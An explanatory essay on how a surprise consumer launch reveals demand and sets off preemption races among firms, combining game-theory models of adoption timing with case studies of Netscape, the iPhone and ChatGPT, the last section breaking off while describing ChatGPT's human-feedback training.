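# How a surprise consumer launch can turn latent AI capability into a competitive race

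## How a product launch changes what rival labs want to do

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as labs, compete in two ways. They train better models, which takes months and a great deal of computing power, and they turn models they already have into products people want to use, which can take a few weeks. When one lab's product attracts many users, its rivals have to reconsider when to release their own, how long to test beforehand, and which projects to drop. This pattern is older than AI, but the best-known case is OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose popularity after its release in November 2022 surprised its own makers.

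By the early 1980s, economists were modeling firms that had to choose when to adopt a new technology while a competitor made the same choice. They found that such firms can end up adopting it earlier than any of them would like, even when each one reasons correctly. Much of this carries over to AI, but the firms in the early models knew what the market was worth, while AI labs often find out only when somebody launches a product.

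### The basic terms

A *latent capability* is something an AI system can already do that most people do not know about or cannot easily use. For example, a model's ability to draft excellent business letters is latent if only programmers who pay for access through a developer interface can use it.

*Packaging* is the interface, price, access and tuning that turn an existing model's capability into a product. An example is offering the same letter-writing model through a free chat window on a phone.

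*Revealed demand* is information about the size of a market that appears only once somebody sells the product or gives it away. If ten million people try a new chatbot in its first month, every competitor learns something about demand that it could not have learned from a survey.

*Preemption* means acting earlier than one otherwise would, so that a rival does not act first. For example, a lab that wanted to test until September preempts a rival when it releases in June because it expects the rival to release in July.

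Packaging matters so much here because rivals can copy it quickly. If a popular product depends on a new model that nobody else has, other labs may need a year to respond, even if they want to move faster. When several labs already have the capability, the main delay between deciding to respond and releasing a product is the testing they had planned.

### What rivals learn from a launch

A competitor can learn from a launch how large the market is, how far the launching lab has progressed, and that a rival has begun to establish an early position. This information tends to arrive in the same week, so it is easy to conflate, but a lab can reveal one of these things without the others. For example, publishing a strong test score without a product shows a lab's progress but not demand. A lab can also be first to launch an app that nobody wants, and so lead a market that turns out to be worth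 very little.

News about demand changes the expected payoff for every firm at once, including firms that had dismissed the market. It can end a long period of inactivity. *Miracle on Sixth Avenue* studies a stretch of Manhattan that lay dormant for years and then revived very fast. The paper explains both the long vacancy and the quick turnaround with one simple model, in which information spills over from one firm to the next. In a model of that kind, new information can revive the street even if little else about it changes.

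News of a competitor's progress can make rivals race harder or give up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can make its competitors give up, because they expect never to overtake it. The result depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader, and AI labs plausibly can. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measured how often each leading lab improves its own best benchmark scores and found typical gaps of about 2.6 to 4.8 months, so a lead in model quality seldom looks final. A launch is also a poor measure of a lead, because the product may contain nothing that rivals lack, or the lab may have something much stronger that it hasn't released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes unreleased capability in its model of the AI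 race through a deployment lag, the time between when a company has a capability internally and when outsiders can observe it.

If users form habits, or developers build on whatever comes first, a lab gains by launching before a given rival. This gain is the *early-mover premium*, and there is some evidence for it in AI. *Racing to Release* (2026) looked at open-source language models that developers had derived from other models. Those that took longer to come out received less recognition from the community, and the pattern held in 11 of the 12 months studied. Models released among many similar ones also received less. These findings are correlations, and recognition among developers is very different from profit.

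In other markets, the premium for moving early can be negative. *Late-movers outperform first-movers in export markets* (Economic Research Forum, 2020) uses customs data from several countries, including Egypt and Jordan, to show that the first exporters into a foreign market sell less there than those who enter later. The later exporters learn from the pioneers whether the market exists, without paying to find out themselves. So a lab has to estimate how much an early position is worth, and its estimate can be wrong.

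### The preemption game

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) gives the standard account of why firms rush. In its model, two identical firms can each adopt a new technology, once and irreversibly. The cost of adopting falls over time, at a slowing rate. A firm that adopts first earns more before its rival adopts than after. Each firm sees immediately when the other adopts, and neither can commit in advance to waiting.

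Such a game can be solved by working backward from the end. Once one firm has adopted, the other has no one left to race, so it waits until date T, when a little more delay would no longer save enough to cover the profit it gives up. Both firms can work out T beforehand, so they know how long the first to adopt will have the market to itself.

Before either firm has adopted, there is a date that would suit the first adopter best if it didn't have to worry about its rival. But the firm that adopts on that date will come out ahead of the other, so a firm that expects to be left waiting will adopt a day sooner. Its rival anticipates this and moves a day before that. Adopting earlier is more expensive, but each firm would still rather pay more than be second.

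The stepping back stops when there is nothing left to gain by it. For a firm that goes first at time t, the advantage over going second is

(extra profit earned between t and T) − (extra cost of adopting at t instead of T).

The advantage of adopting first rather than second is positive at the date the first adopter would prefer. It shrinks as the adoption date moves earlier, and the first adoption happens at the date where it reaches zero. At any earlier date, a firm would rather be second. Fudenberg and Tirole call this outcome rent equalization. The leader and the follower end up with the same payoff, since adopting early uses up the leader's whole advantage.

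Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) give a numerical example in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*. A lone adopter earns 440 per unit of time, each of two adopters earns 300, and the cost of adopting starts at 20,000 and falls by about a fifth per unit of time. Without the threat of preemption, the first firm would adopt at time 11.4 and the second at 13.0, and they would earn about 611 and 577 over the whole game. The threat of preemption moves the first adoption forward to 10.1, and both firms then earn about 577. The second firm still adopts at 13.0 and earns the same as before, so only the leader is worse off, having given up its extra earnings to stay first.

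Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, describe "excessively" early entry, meaning earlier than a monopolist would choose, and give the example of Apple and Samsung each deciding when to release a new phone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the argument to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. It concludes that once a race is under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate, the only rational choice for either is to race.

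The result depends on what the firms can see and what they stand to gain. Jennifer Reinganum's earlier model, in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), weighed the same profits against the same falling costs, but there each firm in effect fixes its date at the outset and sticks to it. The stepping back needs firms that can watch and respond. (What happens when they cannot see each other's progress is a subject of its own.)

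Fudenberg and Tirole found that when the gain from preempting is small enough, the two firms can also settle on adopting late, at the same time, with neither gaining by moving earlier. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, gives the exact condition: adopting together at some later date must earn each firm at least as much as the best it could get by going first alone. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out that this outcome is impossible if a firm's profits before it adopts are the same whatever its rival has done. Firms will therefore both wait only if they have something to lose, such as income from an older product that a rival's new one would reduce, so a startup with no such income is unlikely to wait.

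A firm can also benefit from waiting. Smirnov and Wait mention later models in which the product improves with time and the second firm to enter does better than the first. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) studies a game in which a player earns something for as long as it waits, and gives that up by moving first. Whether a real market resembles one of these games or Fudenberg and Tirole's is an empirical question, and a launch can change which one it resembles.

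### A worked example: months of testing

In AI, the danger of releasing a faulty product often falls with time. Suppose one lab has launched and two identical labs remain. The next to launch will get 35% of the market and the last will get 15%. A lab that launches without testing faces an expected loss of 20, for example from lawsuits or a product it has to withdraw. Each month of testing reduces that loss by 2, so ten months remove it. The last lab has nobody left to race, so it tests for the full ten months.

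Write V for the value of the market and n for the months of testing that the next lab does. The next lab gets 0.35V − (20 − 2n). The last lab gets 0.15V. The two places are worth the same when

0.20V = 20 − 2n, or n = 10 − 0.1V.

The left-hand side of the first equation is the early-mover premium, which is a fifth of the market. The labs will keep cutting testing until the added risk cancels out the whole premium.

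Before the first launch, nobody knew the market's value, V. The labs thought it had a 10% chance of being worth 100 and a 90% chance of being worth 5, for an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. If they had been competing for these two places on that belief, they would have been indifferent after n = 10 − 1.45 = 8.55 months. The launch showed that the market was worth 100, which reduced n to 0.

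| Months the next lab tests | Its expected loss | Its payoff if V = 14.5 | Its payoff if V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.1 | 35 |
| 9 | 2 | 3.1 | 33 |
| 8.55 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 10 | −4.9 | 25 |
| 0 | 20 | −14.9 | 15 |
| *Payoff of the lab that launches last* | | *2.2* | *15* |

In the third column, a lab with modest hopes for the market stops cutting its testing very soon, because once testing is down to eight and a half months, coming last would be just as good. In the fourth column, the lab doesn't reach that point until it has no testing left. At five months the next place is still worth 25 against 15, so a lab that planned on five months has to expect its rival to plan on four.

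The fall from 8.55 to zero comes entirely from news about demand. Neither lab's model has become better or more dangerous, and the shares have not changed. If both labs could have kept to ten months, they would have collected 50 between them instead of the 30 they get by racing.

If the product had flopped and shown that V was 5, the next lab would have tested for 9.5 months, a little longer than before. A flop has a 90% chance, so the average testing time over both outcomes, 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 0, is again 8.55 months. In this example, learning the size of the market leaves the average unchanged but eliminates testing when the product has a huge number of users, which is when a fault would reach the most people.

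The premium depends on both the size of the market and the gap in market share between the next lab to launch and the last. If the next lab got 30% and the last 20%, the premium would be a tenth of the market, and with V at 100 the labs would stop at five months instead of zero. Anything that makes it easier for users to switch later should narrow that gap.

The example leaves out many factors, some of which would make matters worse. The loss of 20 covers only the lab's own losses, so harm to users or to people who never used the product counts only if the lab also loses by it. The example also assumes that the only downside of spending time on testing is losing its place to a rival, whereas a real lab forgoes revenue every month it waits, and its model becomes outdated. At the pace measured in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a leading lab could improve on its own scores two or three times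 in eight and a half months.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. Real testing probably finds the worst faults first, and if the first month removed far more than a tenth of the risk, a lab would still spend that month testing even in a fierce race. A lab might lose its share as well as a fixed sum after a disastrous release. The example allows only one release date and one kind of testing, but a lab can release to a few users or keep fixing faults after release. Models in which firms choose a level of safety cover these options more fully. The example also has the first lab do nothing after it launches.

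Perhaps the largest simplification is that the launch removes all uncertainty about the market's value. In practice, a rival sees downloads and sign-ups, which may reflect only curiosity, and has to guess how many of those people will stay or pay. It can also use its own research and draw inferences from what other firms do.

### When firms also learn from one another

Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022), in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, built a model around that last point. Two firms are considering entering a market without knowing whether it is good or bad, and each investigates in private. If the market is bad, a firm will eventually find proof of it. If the market is good, no such proof exists, so a firm grows more confident the longer it finds nothing. Entry has a one-off cost. In a good market, a firm earns profit at a higher rate when it is alone than when it shares the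 market, and in a bad market it earns nothing. Each firm sees immediately when the other enters, but not what the entrant earns.

A firm that expects no time alone enters when its belief in the market reaches a threshold,

p* = (λ + r)c / (π + λc),

where λ is the rate at which bad news turns up in a bad market, r is the discount rate, c is the cost of entry and π is the profit from sharing. In one of the cases that Chen and colleagues plot, the firms start out giving the market a 30% chance of being good, λ and r are both 0.1, c is 3 and π is 0.5. The threshold then comes to 75%.

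When one firm enters, the other learns that its rival has found no bad news either. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the rival has been looking. At time 4 in the plotted case, a firm with clean results of its own puts the chance of a good market at 39%. If its rival enters, the rival's clean results raise that estimate to 49%. This is still well below 75%, so the firm stays out and keeps investigating for another 11.5 units of time, while the entrant has the market to itself. Each firm would like to be that entrant, and Chen and colleagues call this stretch of the game the *preemption phase*.

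By time 10 the same firm has reached 54% on its own, and a rival's entry would take it to 76%, past the threshold, so the firm would follow immediately. The first to enter now gets a monopoly only if its rival has already found out that the market is worthless, in which case the monopoly has no value. Each firm would therefore rather the other took the risk of going first. This is the *waiting phase*, and it resembles a war of attrition in game theory, where both sides lose by waiting and the one that holds out longer wins.

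The phases come in this order because of what the firms learn over time. Early on, neither firm knows much, so entering the market reveals little to its rival. Later, entry reveals a lot. Between the two phases, neither firm enters, because going first is no longer an advantage and neither is yet confident enough to enter without a period alone in the market.

Some markets never have a pioneer because the advantage of being alone in the market is too small. In the case above, a lone firm earns 1 and a firm that shares the market earns 0.5, which is a large enough gap for a firm to enter early. If a sharing firm earned 0.6 instead, both firms would wait. Chen and colleagues show that early entry becomes more likely as the gap grows and when firms start out more optimistic.

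An outsider watching such a market would see one of four outcomes. Neither firm enters. One firm enters and the other never does, which happens only when the market is bad. One firm enters and the other follows after a long delay, which means the first entered during the preemption phase. Or both firms enter almost together, which means the first entered during the waiting phase.

The last two patterns give a rule of thumb that Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2021) stated in an earlier version of the paper. When entries fall close together, the market probably "was already ripe when the first entrant arrived". When they are far apart, the first firm was probably a pioneer that entered while the market was still very uncertain. In the model, entry tends to be too early to maximize the two firms' combined profit when the second firm comes late, and too late when it follows at once, so a flurry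 of launches may look rushed even though the firms hesitated too long.

The corollary is a useful corrective to the idea that firms rush recklessly to launch, but it would be a mistake to apply it directly to the timing of AI releases, because it concerns the firms' profits. Chen and colleagues also consider what consumers gain, which makes earlier entry look better, but they leave out harm to anyone else. A launch that comes later than is best for the industry's profits could therefore still be too early to be safe.

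Preemption alone can also produce clusters. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show this with three firms that know everything about the market and have nothing to learn from one another. Using the cost curve from their two-firm game, suppose that a firm earns 440 when alone, 300 when there are two and 150 when there are three. Being third is so much worse than being second that competition for second place brings the second adoption forward to about time 11.0. A firm that wanted some time alone would have to adopt even earlier, and earning 440 instead of 300 would not justify the cost. So the first two firms adopt together at 11.0, and the third follows at 15.9. If the middle figure is 240 instead, the first two adopt separately, at 10.5 and 12.4. Two labs may therefore launch within days of each other because each wants to avoid coming third, even if neither has learned anything from the other.

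A surprise launch also breaks one of the assumptions behind the rule. Chen and colleagues assume that firms can see each other enter but not how well the entrant does, which is reasonable because profits take time to show. But a free app's user numbers can be public within a week. Rivals may then rush in because the launch changed their minds, as in the worked example, so their entry doesn't show that they already thought the market was ripe.

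Chen and colleagues examined the case where an entrant discovers the state of the market almost at once and its competitors can see whether it stays or leaves. The benefit of preemption then disappears, and each firm waits for the other to enter. By that reasoning, a lab that understood how much its launch would reveal might never have gone first.

Rasmusen and Yoon (2010) reach a similar conclusion by a different approach in *First versus Second-Mover Advantage with Information Asymmetry*. They study two firms choosing between a big market and a small one, when one firm has better information about which is which. If its information is only slightly better, both firms want to go first and claim a market for themselves. If its information is very good, it prefers to delay, because its choice would show its competitor which market is bigger. If the big market pays a lone firm 3, the small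 one pays 1, and sharing halves what each firm gets, the better-informed firm starts to prefer delay when it is right about 83% of the time.

Launches that set off races often surprise the companies behind them, perhaps partly because a lab that is sure of an enormous market has a reason to keep quiet until it can make the most of it. A lab that thinks it is releasing a minor demonstration has no such reason, and it unknowingly shows rivals how large the market is. To tell whether the launch changed rivals' plans or the market was already ripe, we need to know what the rivals believed beforehand and whether they already had a product of their own waiting.

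## Netscape in 1995 and the iPhone in 2007

Two launches outside AI left unusually good records of what rivals believed beforehand. An antitrust trial made public many of Microsoft's internal emails about Netscape, which made the first popular commercial web browser. Google engineers have described how Apple's iPhone changed their plans, and another lawsuit made some of those plans public. For each launch, we can ask what already existed, what the launch revealed, how fast rivals changed course, and what happened to quality or security.

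### Netscape's early start

In 1993 people could already browse the web with a mouse. The best-known program for it was Mosaic, written by Marc Andreessen, Eric Bina and others at the University of Illinois. Andreessen went on to found Netscape with Jim Clark, who had earlier founded the computer maker Silicon Graphics. In *Netscape IPO 20-year anniversary*, an oral history compiled by Lashinsky (2015), Netscape's founders recall first planning an online gaming business with Nintendo. When that fell through, Andreessen suggested hiring his old colleagues to write a "Mosaic killer". Clark replied that he didn't know how they would make money from it, but he would pay for it.

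Others had the same idea, including Spyglass, a small software company that had licensed the Mosaic name. Eric Sink, who led its browser team, writes in *Memoirs From the Browser Wars* (2003) that he began work on Spyglass's browser on April 5, 1994, before Netscape existed. After Spyglass released its second version, he heard a Netscape developer complain that managers had moved their schedule up by six months, and he took Spyglass to be the reason. If he was right, the startups were preempting each other before anyone knew what the market was worth.

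Netscape released a test version of its browser on October 15, 1994, and asked the public to find the bugs, then an unusual step. The finished browser, Navigator, followed on December 15. By New Year a few million copies were in use, according to Mike Homer, later Netscape's head of marketing. This showed that many people wanted to browse the web, but nobody could say where the revenue would come from, so Netscape let 15 or 20 people go around the same time.

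Netscape went public on August 9, 1995, offering 5 million shares at $28. According to The 1995 Blog (2020), trading opened at $71 and closed at $58.25, although the company had yet to make a profit. The response surprised even its bankers. Frank Quattrone of Morgan Stanley told Lashinsky that the bank had worried more that week about selling securities for a tractor company.

Netscape's share offering is a good example of preemption. Its chief executive and finance chief thought it was too early to go public. Quattrone said the cautious board members were persuaded because Microsoft might include a browser in Windows as soon as September.

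### Why Microsoft reacted

Microsoft was already responding to the internet before Netscape went public, so Netscape's share price could not have prompted it. Bill Gates sent his executives the memo "The Internet Tidal Wave" on May 26, 1995, more than ten weeks before the offering, and Microsoft's own browser, Internet Explorer, reached computer makers in July.

The best evidence on Microsoft's motives is the *Findings of Fact* that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued in 1999 in United States v. Microsoft. The judge found that Navigator's reception alarmed Microsoft as soon as the browser came out, and that the company was mainly worried about Windows. Most programs ran only on the operating system they were written for, and most were written for Windows, so most people bought Windows. Navigator ran on several operating systems, and developers could write programs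 that relied on the browser instead of the operating system. If enough of them did, a customer's choice of operating system would matter much less.

Microsoft chose to give up the profits of the browser market. Early in 1995 its staff had considered charging for Internet Explorer, and by the middle of the year they knew that Netscape earned a good part of its revenue from browser licenses. Senior executives still set the price at zero. From 1995 on, the company spent more than $100 million a year developing the browser, and the team grew from five or six developers to more than a thousand by 1999.

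In the preemption game, a follower moves sooner if the leader's product also reduces the follower's existing income. That describes Microsoft better than a race to be first, which it had already lost. In the memo, which Petri's *20 Years Later* (2015) reprints in full, Gates put Netscape's share of browser use at 70% and wrote that a decent browser alone would not get people to switch. He made it a major goal to have computer makers preinstall Microsoft's browser.

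The District Court traced how the browser's place in Windows changed:

| Date | Microsoft's plan or action |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1994 | Windows 95 will include basic software for connecting to the internet, but no browser |
| Early June 1995 | A browser will come in a separate package, for which customers pay |
| July 1995 | Internet Explorer comes free with the copies of Windows 95 that computer makers install, and they may not remove it |
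| August 1996 | Browser code shares files with the operating system, which makes it hard to remove |
| January 1997 | Windows 98 will wait for Internet Explorer 4, even if it misses the Christmas season |

Microsoft could move from the second row to the third in weeks because it had licensed most of what it needed from Spyglass. Sink spent a couple of weeks in Redmond helping to fit Spyglass's browser into Windows 95. On his first night he left at 11:30 and was among the first to go. He describes Internet Explorer 2 as the Spyglass product with few changes. According to *Programming Windows*, the original license was for a flat fee, so Microsoft paid nothing extra per copy to give the browser away with Windows 95.

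### Was Microsoft already on its way?

Steven Sinofsky, who was Gates's technical assistant at the time, disputes the popular story that Microsoft ignored the internet until Netscape frightened it. In *029. Telling the Untold Story*, a chapter of his online memoir *Hardcore Software*, he writes that the work began long before the 1995 memo, and documents from the period support him. In *Windows*, a memo to senior colleagues dated January 25, 1994, Allard (1994) pointed out that two more computers joined the internet every minute. *028. Pivotal Offsite* describes a day-long company meeting about the internet on April 6, when Netscape was only just hiring. That same month, Gates promised to invest in becoming a leader in internet support, as Sinofsky quotes in *023. ThinkWeeks*.

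Other insiders remember it differently. *Doing Windows, Part 11* (2022) quotes a manager on the team building Microsoft's own online service, a planned competitor to America Online, as saying "We were not thinking about the Internet at all". *Inside Microsoft*, BusinessWeek's cover story of July 1996, described the company's public response as muted until the autumn of 1995. Sinofsky has an interest in the earlier date, and he says he and his colleagues agreed on a timeline before BusinessWeek's reporter called. The two accounts could both be true, since Microsoft had many teams.

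Gates was also learning from sources other than Netscape. In one of the trial emails that Luu summarizes in *us v ms*, Gates marvels at a FedEx page where customers could look up a package by its number. FedEx had set it up without negotiating with Microsoft or anyone else.

Navigator's success explains why the browser became free and impossible to avoid, but not why Microsoft took up the internet. The District Court accepted that Microsoft might have charged nothing anyway, since IBM had announced in September 1994 that its operating system would include web browsing at no extra charge. But the court found that only the threat to Windows could explain the rest of Microsoft's campaign, such as paying America Online for each subscriber it converted to Internet Explorer.

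The rule of thumb about clustered entry also suggests that the market was already ripe. Internet Explorer came out seven months after Navigator, and Spyglass and IBM entered around the same time. This timing is weak evidence, because competitors could have been reacting to Navigator's visible success. Spyglass and IBM had made their plans before Navigator came out, which is stronger evidence.

The preemption game doesn't cover some of what Microsoft did, because a firm in it can choose only its own date. In June 1995 Microsoft's representatives proposed that Netscape leave the underlying browser technology for Windows 95 to Microsoft. Netscape declined, and Microsoft then withheld technical information that Netscape needed, providing it only in late October. As a result, Netscape's browser for Windows 95 missed most of the holiday season.

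Being first did not protect Netscape for long. Most people who would use the web had not yet chosen a browser, and they tended to keep the one that came with their computer. Sink writes that Spyglass had sold its browser technology to 120 companies, and that one of them "slaughtered the other 119". America Online agreed to buy Netscape for $4 billion in stock, and the deal closed in March 1999.

### Did the rush make Windows less secure?

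Internet Explorer's first version was plainly worse than Navigator. By late 1996 some reviewers rated the two about equally, and a year later as many preferred Microsoft's browser as Netscape's. Competition very quickly improved the browser features that reviewers could compare.

Security was harder for a customer to judge. Gates had seen the danger in his 1995 memo, where he asked for a way for websites to send program code to a PC without opening a "virus hole". In the same memo, he told every product team to "go overboard on Internet features".

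The District Court found that mixing browser code into Windows made a browser crash more likely to bring down the whole computer, and made it easier for a virus that got in through the browser to infect the rest of the system. Windows 98 also sometimes opened Internet Explorer for people who had chosen Navigator, which exposed them to risks specific to Microsoft's browser. Microsoft argued that binding the two preserved the integrity of Windows, but the judge called that argument specious.

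Haste doesn't explain this harm well. Microsoft set out to bind the browser to Windows in late 1995 or early 1996 and worked on it for more than two years. When executives had to choose between shipping Windows 98 for Christmas and integrating the browser more deeply, they delayed the release. Competition shaped what the engineers built, and the longer schedule let them build more of it.

On January 15, 2002, Gates sent all employees another memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. He reversed the old priority by telling teams to choose fixing security problems over adding features when they couldn't do both. Gates cited computer viruses and the attacks of September 2001, and did not mention Netscape or the browser contest. Craig Mundie, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in eWeek's *Trusting in Microsoft* (2002) that the company had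 spent two years moving from "feature-rich by default" to "secure by default".

Microsoft's later accounts give more immediate causes. *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) names the "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda attacks. In *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls explaining vulnerabilities to Gates for two hours in December 2001 and giving him his book on secure programming, which Gates read over the weekend.

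The three attacks are only partly connected to the browser contest. "I Love You" spread when people opened an email attachment. Code Red broke into Microsoft's web server software. Nimda spread in several ways, including through a flaw in Internet Explorer. Little of the browser's 1995 code can have been to blame, since Sink describes the fourth version, from 1997, as close to a rewrite. The web server was part of the same push, because Gates had told his teams in 1995 that their server products needed to beat Netscape's.

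The contest seems to have strengthened a habit of putting features first and left Windows with a design that helped attacks spread. Nobody can say how much safer Windows would have been without Netscape. Windows ran on most of the world's PCs, so attackers would have targeted it anyway.

### What was new about the iPhone

Touch-screen phones were more than a decade old when Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone on January 9, 2007. IBM had sold one, the Simon, in 1994. Business users already read email on BlackBerrys, made by Research In Motion (RIM), and on Palm's Treo. LG was about to sell the Prada, whose screen responded to a fingertip.

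Apple still had a lot to invent. Its engineers spent more than two years fitting a version of the Mac's operating system onto a phone and building a glass screen that could track several fingers at once. Andy Grignon, a senior engineer on the project, told the journalist Fred Vogelstein that the phones were so unreliable when Jobs announced them that he had to demonstrate their features in a fixed order to avoid a crash. The iPhone went on sale almost six months later, on June 29.

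The iPhone is a much weaker case of latent capability than the browser. Microsoft could license a working browser from Spyglass, but no supplier could sell Apple's rivals a finished equivalent of the iPhone.

Companies often learn what a rival can build and how much demand there is for it at the same time, but the iPhone's competitors learned these months apart. They saw what Apple could build in January 2007, and they learned about demand only after the phone went on sale in June and Apple sold a million in 74 days. In between, they could still doubt that the iPhone mattered, and Jim Balsillie, RIM's co-chief executive, said publicly that Apple was one more entrant in a busy market.

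The first iPhone also had security problems. Within weeks of its release, researchers showed that a malicious web page could take control of it, partly because its programs ran with full access to the phone.

### How Android changed its plans

Google bought Android, a small phone software company, in 2005. By January 2007 the team was working on two phones. One, code-named Sooner, had a keyboard like a BlackBerry's and no touch screen, and Google planned to release it first. The other, Dream, had a touch screen and a slide-out keyboard.

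Vogelstein's book *Dogfight* (2013) gives the dramatic version of what followed. Andy Rubin, who led Android, watched Jobs's presentation from a car in Las Vegas and concluded that Google would not ship Sooner, its planned first phone. Chris DeSalvo, an Android engineer, thought the team would have to start over. Google dropped Sooner and put its effort into Dream.

Dianne Hackborn, another Android engineer, has disputed how much of an upheaval this was. She says the two phones ran basically the same software. Sooner was the safe choice because it adapted a phone that the manufacturer HTC already made, while Dream needed new hardware. A 2006 Google planning document, disclosed in litigation between Apple and Samsung, supports both sides. In it, Google ruled out touch screens for the first product but added that nothing fundamental in the design prevented it from supporting them later.

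Dream went on sale as the T-Mobile G1 in October 2008, 21 months after Jobs's presentation. Google had hoped to have a phone out around the end of 2007, so the iPhone seems to have delayed Google's first phone, the reverse of preemption. Apple had raised the standard for new phones, so launching Sooner early would have secured a position that was no longer worth much.

The G1 was unpolished despite the added time. It had no on-screen keyboard until an update in 2009. Soon after the phone's release, users discovered that it also sent whatever they typed to a hidden command line with full control of the system, so typing "reboot" could restart it. Google fixed the fault quickly. The hidden command line looks like a testing tool that somebody forgot to switch off, though that alone doesn't show that the iPhone caused the oversight.

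### The BlackBerry Storm

RIM's response fits the idea of a harmful rush much better. AT&T had the exclusive right to sell the iPhone in the United States, and its competitor Verizon wanted a touch-screen phone to compete with the iPhone. RIM agreed to make one, the Storm. It had no physical keyboard, and its whole screen moved when pressed so that it felt like a button.

Verizon began selling it on November 21, 2008, a week before the start of the Christmas shopping season. Reviewers reported freezes and sudden restarts. Two months after the launch, Balsillie told the Wall Street Journal that the companies had made the November date "by the skin of their teeth" after missing one in October. He described early software faults as part of the new reality of making complex phones in large numbers.

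The Storm sold well at first, with about half a million bought in the first month or so. The worst figures on its quality came out years later, in *Losing the Signal* (2015) by the journalists Jacquie McNish and Sean Silcoff. They describe a meeting at which Verizon told RIM that almost all of the roughly one million Storms shipped in 2008 needed replacing, and that many of the replacements were faulty too. Verizon wanted close to $500 million in compensation.

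That figure needs some care because it came from a customer that was asking for money, and it counts phones that needed replacing, which buyers did not necessarily return for a refund. It also doesn't separate faults that more testing would have caught from a screen design that might have failed on any schedule. Balsillie's remarks are better evidence of haste, since he had little reason to exaggerate it.

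RIM could no longer preempt Apple, which had been selling iPhones for 17 months, but it could still take second place by making the touch-screen phone that Verizon would promote. In the three-firm version of the preemption game, competition for second place can lead a firm to launch earlier if coming third is much worse, and RIM's position looked a lot like that. The Storm reached Verizon's stores first, but a year later Verizon put its marketing behind the Droid instead, a Motorola phone that ran Google's Android.

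## The launch of ChatGPT and the models that already existed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. At least three other AI labs already had chatbots with similar abilities, and OpenAI itself had been selling access to closely related models for most of the year. All of these systems ran on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. This training enables them to write, translate and answer questions.

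### What the labs already had

OpenAI published its GPT-3 model in May 2020 and soon gave selected developers access through an application programming interface (API), which let their own software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI opened the API to everyone in November 2021. Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, gives these dates and quotes a June 2022 tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-3 took about 24 months to reach a million sign-ups. In January 2022 developers also got InstructGPT, a version tuned to follow instructions. The model underneath ChatGPT belongs to the next series, GPT-3.5, and finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI's (2022) launch announcement.

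Google had a chatbot called LaMDA, which became famous when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said it was sentient. About a week after ChatGPT came out, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* described LaMDA as more capable than ChatGPT. Few outsiders could check this, and the people quoted had worked on LaMDA, though they were better placed to explain why Google had kept it from the public. Gaurav Nemade, its first product manager, said the company thought hard about anything that could damage its reputation, and chatbots often gave wrong answers in a confident tone. Google also earns its money from clicks on ads beside search results, and nobody had worked out how to fit ads into a conversation.

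Google therefore had a lot of income that a good chatbot might reduce. In the preemption game, a firm in this position can do well by waiting, as long as its rivals wait too.

Google's DeepMind introduced a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* notes that DeepMind had trained Sparrow with human feedback, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and that Sparrow could also search the internet. DeepMind gave it 23 rules of conduct but warned that the rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use.

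### Anthropic's decision to wait

Anthropic, a startup that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, already had a first version of its chatbot Claude when ChatGPT launched. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, the company trained it in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. But Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME magazine, that the training finished that summer, about three months before ChatGPT appeared.

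At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company delayed the model's release because it wasn't sure how safe the model was or whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. He put the delay at roughly six months. Claude came out in March 2023, so that figure fits a model finished in late summer 2022 better than one finished that spring.

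Amodei later said on a podcast, as NDTV reported, that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting to release Claude and that "probably the world gained a few months". The gain can't have been longer than the time between Claude's completion and ChatGPT's release, which was between three and eight months. It could have been much shorter, because releasing Claude to a few thousand curious programmers in August 2022 might not have started a race.

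Nearly everything known about Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude comes from the company, which has benefited from the decision. Perrigo writes that many people working on AI safety took it as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. Amodei told Perrigo that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

In the podcast interview, Amodei also said that a couple of other companies could see how powerful these models were. If so, the leading labs had little to learn from ChatGPT about what the technology could do, though none of them knew how many people wanted it.

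### What ChatGPT added

OpenAI tuned ChatGPT for conversation using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it had already used for InstructGPT. First, human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, sometimes with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, and trained a GPT-3.5 model to imitate them.

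Next, the trainers chatted with the resulting chatbot. OpenAI picked some of its messages at random, generated several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them from best to worst. It used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored higher with the reward model, and repeated the process several times.

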